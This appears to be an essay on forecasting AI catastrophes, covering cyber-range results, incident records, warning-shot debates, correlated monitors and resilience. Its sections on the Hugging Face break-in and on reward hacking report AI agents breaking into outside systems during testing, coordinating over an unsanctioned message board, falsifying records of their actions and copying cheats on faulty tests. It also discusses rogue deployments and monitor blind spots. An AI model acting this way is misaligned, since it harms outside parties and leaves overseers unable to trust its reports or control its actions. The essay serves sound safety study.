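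AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It has stronger security controls and, unlike earlier ranges, no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the totals as 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

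AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." He gave no date, so nobody can score this expectation properly. But few people outside the AI companies had better data on the trend than AISI's staff, and they were surprised. The result is limited because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and a misconfiguration affected the test.

Success on a long attack can arrive suddenly even when skill improves smoothly. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, all of which must succeed:

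| Success rate on each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Real models can retry a failed step, so the relation is looser than this. But a forecaster who knows only that every attempt so far has failed can tell very little about how close the first success is. AISI also counts how many steps of The Last Ones each model completes, and forecasters can extrapolate from that count before any model finishes. The count serves much the same purpose as the elicitation probability does for rare behaviour.

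Forecasters also need to agree on what counts as crossing a threshold. One way to reach the "Critical" cyber level in OpenAI's safety framework is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached this level. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside assessment, found serious risks but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI said in December that its results supported a "Critical" rating for Astra. The assessors used different targets, so they may all be right, but whether a forecast of when a model would reach "Critical" was correct would depend on whose test was used to judge it.

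Like the rare-behaviour method, a capability trend can forecast values beyond those observed, in this case higher levels of a skill that researchers already measure. It cannot reveal a skill that none of the tasks require, or help predict what a model will do with a skill when nobody has asked it to attack anything.

### What incident records contain

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, gather news reports and other public accounts of harm involving AI and group them by incident. A typical entry describes what happened, which system was involved and who was harmed. Developers and researchers can use the collections to see what kinds of failure have already occurred and to check whether a new product might repeat them.

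Incident collections are much less useful for estimating probabilities. The bank warning model was trained on quiet quarters as well as pre-crisis ones, but an incident collection contains only failures and doesn't record how often people used a system without trouble. If reported incidents double in a year while use triples, the rate per use has fallen by a third, even though the higher count makes the systems look more dangerous. Press attention also affects the count, and a failure inside a company's own test environment may never become public.

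AI companies could fill much of this gap because they have transcripts of runs in which nothing went wrong. METR wants them to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. Evaluators have incidents too. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes one that AISI reported in August, in which agents in one of its tests acted against real people in ways that went beyond their task.

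Learning from incidents works best when a familiar failure recurs, either in the same place or in a new one, such as another company's test environment. Whether it can help anticipate the next serious incident depends on how much that incident differs from past ones.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, agents running on two of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

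Many of the agents had an impossible task. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the way the task requires. The agents instead looked for ways to fool the automatic scoring, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers.

METR's three investigators, one of them from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI set the dates they could cover. They had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. They warn that those agents made mistakes and sometimes took the attackers' reasoning at face value. The account of motives is less certain than the scale of the incident, which is well supported.

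OpenAI had some warning before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to agents using a message board and decided the evaluation did not need to stop. METR dates the start of the attack to 11 July, two weeks after the alert and about six weeks after the first observations.

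The training data also contained a possible cause. Axios reports that during one training run, agents increasingly probed and exploited their environment when their normal tools failed, and that some received a reward for it. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. People underestimated these signals, as they did the first reports of COVID-19.

In hindsight, the June alert may seem a better predictor than it was. Its predictive value depends on how many similar alerts were not followed by an incident, just as an outbreak system's value depends on how often it raises false alarms. OpenAI later found that its automated review system flagged many of the dangerous actions in transcripts from the incident, but this tested the system on only one known case. A company deciding when to stop an evaluation also needs to know how many harmless runs the system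 would flag.

Published evidence had pointed to parts of the incident. AISI's spring results showed that models could carry out long attacks on simulated networks, and researchers already knew that agents sometimes cheat on tests. But the cheating they knew about mostly involved one agent at a time. Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the typical publicly known case six months earlier was a single agent altering its tests or opening an answer file.

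Cotra, one of METR's investigators, started the work after OpenAI had announced the break-in, but still expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately to get the answers. Cotra was surprised by the scale, the amount of messaging, the agents that ran experiments to help the group at the risk of failing their own tasks, and the agents that tried to falsify records of their actions. METR found falsified entries, all small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

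The agents could fail together, like the two backup pumps that a single flood disables. Multiplying the rate at which one isolated agent attacks outside systems by the number of agents would have meant assuming that they act independently. Once the agents could communicate, one agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others.

Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents in which their own models had hacked real systems during testing. An event can be absent from the public record because it never happened, or because nobody looked for it or reported it.

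At the end of August 2026, Cotra forecast that by February 2027 leading agents would probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running covertly inside an AI company without its permission. The forecast may be difficult to score because it concerns what agents could do, and because a successful deployment would be hidden.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Researchers can deliberately set up experiments in which agents influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems that each had one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and an agent could pass it only by writing code that the instructions forbade. An honest agent would submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

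When agents running on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents running on the same model into teams that shared a record of which submissions had passed. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheating submission pass, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These figures show that an accurate measure of how often single agents cheat can badly underestimate cheating in a team. In a team of 16 whose members each cheat independently 7% of the time, about one agent cheats on average, and there is a 69% chance that at least one does. If the tests accept one agent's cheat and 94% of the others copy it after seeing it, about 15 of the 16 end up cheating.

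Detecting cheats did not reliably prevent further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected", still cheated. This may be because the record showed them working code regardless of the label. The label still had an effect, since agents in direct comparisons copied the same cheat much more often when the record marked it as accepted.

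Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Evidently, cheating doesn't always spread to agents exposed to it, and the rate on one task may not predict the rate on another.

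The results also vary by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. These differences between models may not hold elsewhere, since an earlier study by Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and the first cheat was planted in most experiments, so the experiments are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts in real use.

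Vaid's study did not predict the Hugging Face break-in, since it appeared four months later. But one of the models it tested, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025, and that model's rate of cheating rose from 9% to 86% after agents saw a single accepted cheat. Someone could have found this effect more than a year before the break-in by testing agents in groups. Unlike extrapolation from single-agent tests, experiments like this can reveal a new mechanism before it causes a crisis, but only if someone thinks of the mechanism and tests for it.

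## How far the record applies to AI catastrophes

Nobody can test a warning system on past AI catastrophes, because there have been none. But models of storms and banking crises did best when a new event repeated processes they had already learned, and parts of an AI catastrophe might involve familiar processes too. The table compares four scenarios that worry researchers and governments. The lead times are rough judgements based on the nearest past cases.

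| Scenario | Nearest past cases | Kind of novelty | Data available | Likely lead time | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic begun with AI help | Natural pandemics; the 2001 anthrax letters | New mechanism at the start, familiar spread | Many outbreaks, very few biological attacks | Perhaps months during preparation; days to weeks after the first cases | AI developers, DNA suppliers and police, then health agencies |
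| A market crash driven by similar AI traders | The 1987 crash; hedge fund losses in August 2007; the 2010 flash crash | Familiar mechanism, new traders and speed | Plentiful prices and some simulations, little on AI traders under stress | Months if someone measures how alike the traders are; minutes to hours once selling starts | Trading firms, exchanges, central banks |
| A cyberattack that spreads across infrastructure | WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017 | New size | Records of flaws and attacks; tests on simulated networks | Weeks or months if the flaw is known, otherwise perhaps none | Software makers, infrastructure operators, governments |
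| Loss of control over AI agents | The break-ins during AI tests in 2026 | New size, possibly a new mechanism | Transcripts and experiments, but no catastrophe | Unknown; about six weeks from the first signs to the Hugging Face attack | AI companies, data-centre operators, governments |

A virus made with an AI model's help would probably spread much as natural viruses do, so the surveillance systems that detected COVID-19 could detect it too. They would have less time if the attacker infected many people at once. Any warning before the release would have to come from signs such as suspicious DNA orders or suspicious conversations with AI models. There have been too few biological attacks for a system to learn which of those signs predict one.

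Cyberattacks have a longer record, which shows that even timely warnings can fail to prevent damage. NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in June 2017, spread around the world within hours and did about $10 billion of damage. It spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier. AI could make such attacks more common. TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability* reports the governor's concern that models are getting better at exploiting vulnerabilities. AI could also create new weak points. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming integral to American infrastructure faster than safeguards can keep up. If many operators come to depend on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all, and records of older attacks would contain nothing about it.

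### The case that smaller failures will come first

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, argues in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that people will get warnings. Barak accepts that AI systems deeply built into the economy could do unlimited damage if they all turned malicious at once, but thinks people would probably first see "multiple failures along the way that are growing in magnitude".

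The argument is that AI improves continuously, different dangerous skills arrive at different times, and companies deploy each version in the real world. If models tend to act against their instructions, this should cause small accidents long before it can cause an enormous one. Safety researchers would then only have to extrapolate from the latest version to the next, with new evidence each time, rather than directly from today's models to a far more powerful one.

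Some of the record supports this, in cases where a larger or later event shared a cause with something already observed. A weather model learned something about strong storms in one ocean from strong storms in another. WannaCry exploited the same Windows flaw six weeks before NotPetya did. OpenAI's staff had seen agents using a message board without permission before the attack on Hugging Face.

Developers can also study AI systems far more closely than economists can study banks. In August 2007, many hedge funds discovered how similar their investments were only when they all tried to sell. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, looked for the same problem in AI traders by running them in a simulated market. If N traders each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is

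(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as more traders join. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each decision that the gap between price and true value didn't explain. The variance of this part was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models could not reduce it below about 0.010. Pairs of more capable models were more alike, but this trend comes from 21 pairs of only seven models, so its reported significance is probably overstated.

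In the simulated market, this similarity did no harm while the AI traders had good information. The more of them there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. Every trader then received eight comments per round, which all said that the stated value was 25–30% too high and told the trader to use a lower figure. When all the traders were AI models, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its baseline. Because the comments included an instruction, the experiment may have measured obedience as much as judgement.

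An experiment by Hansen and Lee seems to point the other way. They repeated a classic test of herding, the tendency of traders to ignore their own information and copy others, with language models. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for financial professionals, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). The two results are compatible, because traders that never copy each other can still all sell at once if they misread the same news in the same way. The danger may also extend beyond trading firms. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) studies what could happen if millions of investors took advice from AI systems built on the same few models.

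These experiments give regulators a chance to find a dangerous similarity before the models control any money. However, Ross and colleagues' market contained only AI traders, traders who bought and sold at random, and a market maker that quoted prices. A real crash also involves lenders demanding their money back and investors who panic. The researchers also had to think of shared misinformation before they could test for it. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading systems, calls crashes caused by similar strategies "mechanistically plausible", and this evidence supports little more than that.

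### The case that the first large failure will be different

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book Barak was discussing, think that continuous progress doesn't solve the problem. In the discussion below Barak's post, Yudkowsky distinguishes between failures that people can observe and learn from and a situation in which "failure kills the observer". Lessons from the first still have to apply in the second, however gradual the path between them. In the book, they call the two periods Before and After, with After beginning when AI becomes powerful enough to kill everyone if it tried.

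Their supplement to the book compares this to testing whether a co-worker would make a good dictator by giving him mock power over a town. The townspeople can still remove him, so the test reveals little about what he would do with an army. Similarly, researchers can test AI systems only while those systems have no realistic chance of taking over.

One participant in the discussion replied that two settings can differ in ways that don't matter, as when a machine built in America works in Australia, which it usually does. Another pointed out that an AI system with a 10% chance of taking over might still try if it expected a stronger rival to replace it, and that a failed attempt would be a warning. Barak thinks a model is unlikely to hold back for the sake of its successors instead.

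The two sides disagree about whether the same rule can hold under old and new conditions, as in the wider dispute over unprecedented events. Barak's case is convincing for failures that come from carelessness or bad training, since these should also appear in less capable models. It is weaker for failures that need a capability no earlier model had. The argument requires successive versions to be close in capability, and they aren't always. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, while GPT-6 Astra did so in every completed run.

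Yudkowsky and Soares think there may be some warnings, but doubt that these will be clear or that people will use them well. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the same supplement, they write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots". A disaster that leaves people able to respond would therefore come from a weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say they must hurry to build better defences against pandemics.

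They also argue that learning from a failure requires understanding it. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable causes and changed the spacecraft. AI companies, in their account, mostly retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack provided some of that understanding, but it did not explain what in the models' training had produced agents that would act this way.

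*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, another part of the supplement, illustrates this with OceanGate's Titan submersible. Titan had sensors to warn of damage to its hull. In July 2022 the people aboard heard a loud bang as it surfaced, and the sensor readings changed on later dives. The company kept using it, and in June 2023 the hull imploded, killing all five people on board.

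Competition could lead AI companies to ignore a warning they understand. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster harms everyone. Suppose a company expects its rival to release a dangerous system if it doesn't release its own first, and each system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The company faces the same risk either way, so learning that the disaster would be worse gives it no reason to wait. If it thinks its own system has only a 10% chance, compared with 20% for its rival's, a worse disaster gives it more reason to release first. The result depends on the rival going ahead regardless. Penalties or an enforceable agreement would change the company's incentives, and governments might impose them if the warning were severe enough.

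Deciding in advance what would count as a warning could help, since people find it harder to explain away an event they have promised to take seriously. The 2025 research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests candidates such as an AI system slowly gathering resources or trying and failing to carry out a harmful plan.

### Watching a system that keeps changing

AI companies replace their models every few months, whereas hurricanes obey the same physics every year and even banking systems usually change over decades. Suppose a monitoring system catches all 30 attacks that researchers stage with one version of a model. The 95% lower bound on its detection rate is then about 90%, but that bound strictly applies only to the version they tested. If the researchers count each of those tests as a fifth of a test on a new version, they have the equivalent of six tests, and the bound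 falls to 61%. The fraction they choose is a judgement about how similar the versions are.

But the researchers can repeat all 30 attacks on the new version, perhaps within a day. This largely makes up for each model's short life, as long as the old tests remain relevant.

An AI model may also behave differently in a test than in real use, so good test results are weaker evidence than they seem.

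### Shared blind spots

The warning system may be a language model, with much the same training as the models it monitors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while the study cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula used for AI traders, averaging three forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 reduces error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones, compared with about 2.1 at a correlation of 0.2.

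The comparison probably overstates the problem. If an error is the gap between a forecast and what happened, two forecasters who both correctly say 30% will have identical errors. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects outcomes nobody could have predicted. The human figures also come from other research, which may have used different kinds of questions.

Studies that use questions with known answers avoid the first difficulty. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) adjusts for accuracy and finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This agreement was higher among more accurate models and among models with the same developer or architecture. Ross and colleagues found no clear effect of sharing a developer, but they studied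 only seven models, which is too few to rule one out.

A second monitor adds less protection if its misses are even modestly correlated with the first's. If two monitors each miss 20% of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, 4% of dangerous actions will get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.25, 8% will.

One possible remedy is to look inside the models instead of relying on what they write. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) did this with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Two models both accepted 13.3% of false claims when judged by their written answers and 9.1% when judged by probes. This useful gain came from the probes' greater accuracy. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers (0.28 against 0.25). Measuring such correlations also requires knowing the right answers,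 which are usually missing where people most need monitoring.

Tools that work differently, such as a fixed rule that flags any unexpected connection to the internet, might provide more independent checks. Such a rule would miss many things, but an agent's explanation would not change its result, whereas the AI agents that assisted METR's investigators sometimes found such explanations persuasive.

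### Resilience in place of prediction

Some defences work even if no one knows which disaster is coming. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience "the most neglected component today" of the defences against AI risks and say it must become central. They see aligning AI models with human intentions as only one part of a broad portfolio of defences.

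Kapoor and Narayanan set out the argument more fully in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which defines resilience as the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. When worms began spreading across the internet, companies improved their software, automated their testing, and paid outsiders to report flaws. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. The equivalent for biological attacks would be to screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI. Restricting AI models relies on a single barrier that, they argue, would hold for only a few months, because freely available models soon catch up with the best ones. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* adds that users can cheaply remove the safeguards from some models.

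Backup systems depend less on prediction than alarms do. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a cyberattack that would cost $1 trillion, and that backup systems would halve the damage. They would save $5 billion a year on average. An alarm that leads to an equally effective response would save $5 billion multiplied by its detection rate, minus the cost of false alarms, but nobody knows the detection rate for an attack with no precedent.

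Deciding how much to spend on backups still requires some idea of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), doubted that anyone could estimate it. They argued that a well-founded probability comes either from many similar past events, as in car insurance, or from a precise model, as in poker, and that AI catastrophes have neither. They were also wary of learned alarms, citing one for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that had seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

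The AI Futures Project, which expects very rapid AI progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that nuclear war has the same problem, and people still have to decide how to prepare for it. The reply also cites early March 2020, when some people expected COVID-19 to keep spreading and others thought this too speculative to act on. One case that turned out badly can't settle how to treat speculative risks in general, and the reply also mentions a false alarm, the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. But the group is right that uncertainty about a risk is no reason to act as though the risk were zero.

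How much the disagreement matters depends on the price of the response. If the backups cost $300 million a year, they are worth buying at any annual risk above 0.06%, so someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 10% should both want them. If an equally effective restriction on AI costs $20 billion a year, it is worthwhile only when the annual risk is above 4%, and the same two people will disagree about whether to adopt it.

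Other critics doubt that resilience can be enough. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, considers AI abnormal because its dangers can surprise even its developers, and concludes that this could justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan were answering that essay. The AI Futures Project accepts that ordinary controls are useful while AI is roughly as capable as people, but compares relying on them later to using a good password against a national spy agency. Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, argue that society has already lost its ability to absorb technological shocks consistently, partly because destructive uses are easier to find than constructive ones. Their essay doesn't respond directly to the piece by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, which appeared two days earlier. Neely (2026), in *The neglected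 quadrant in AI strategy*, responds to that piece and mostly agrees, but notes that organisations that redesign themselves quickly may break controls they later turn out to need.

Resilience is most convincing for cyberattacks and market crashes, where people can restore systems and trading afterwards. In a pandemic, it can save many lives but can't undo the deaths. It helps least with the loss of control that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, in which nobody would be left to recover. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the American government is bad at the coordination resilience requires. Money may be less of an obstacle than it was, since Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to the field.

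Resilient societies still need warnings. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend that governments build early-warning systems. With Bommasani, they plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, partly to get early warning of AI that improves itself. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

### Limits triggered by measurements

Another approach is to agree in advance on the response that a given measurement will trigger. American stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. They did so four times in March 2020, although nobody had designed the rule for a pandemic. Such rules can backfire. China dropped its version after four trading days in January 2016, because investors had rushed to sell before the limit stopped them.

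The Bank of England is considering a similar measure for AI trading, a "kill switch" (Computer Weekly, 2026, *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns*). Its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, has said that trading agents that react in unison may require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). A switch could work within seconds, even if nobody knew why prices were falling. But if AI traders made up much of the market, turning them all off would also remove many of the buyers.

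For AI models themselves, the measurement would be a capability, such as the length of hacking task a model can complete. A developer could promise to stop or add protections at a chosen level. That level has to be below the dangerous one, because tests are only occasional and protections take time to build. If the measure doubles every d months, the tests are s months apart and the response takes r months, the limit should be no higher than

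dangerous level × 2^(−(s + r)/d)

The AI Security Institute has produced two estimates of how quickly AI hacking skill doubles: eight months and 4.7 months. If tests run every three months and a response takes six, the limit would have to be 46% of the dangerous level under the first estimate and 27% under the second. The next models improved faster than either estimate. If the doubling time were two months, the limit would have to be about 4%, which would restrict many harmless models.

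Such a limit replaces a forecast of the catastrophe with a forecast of how fast one skill will grow, which is much easier to check. Someone must still know which skill is dangerous and at what level, and a company or government must be willing to stop when a model reaches that level.
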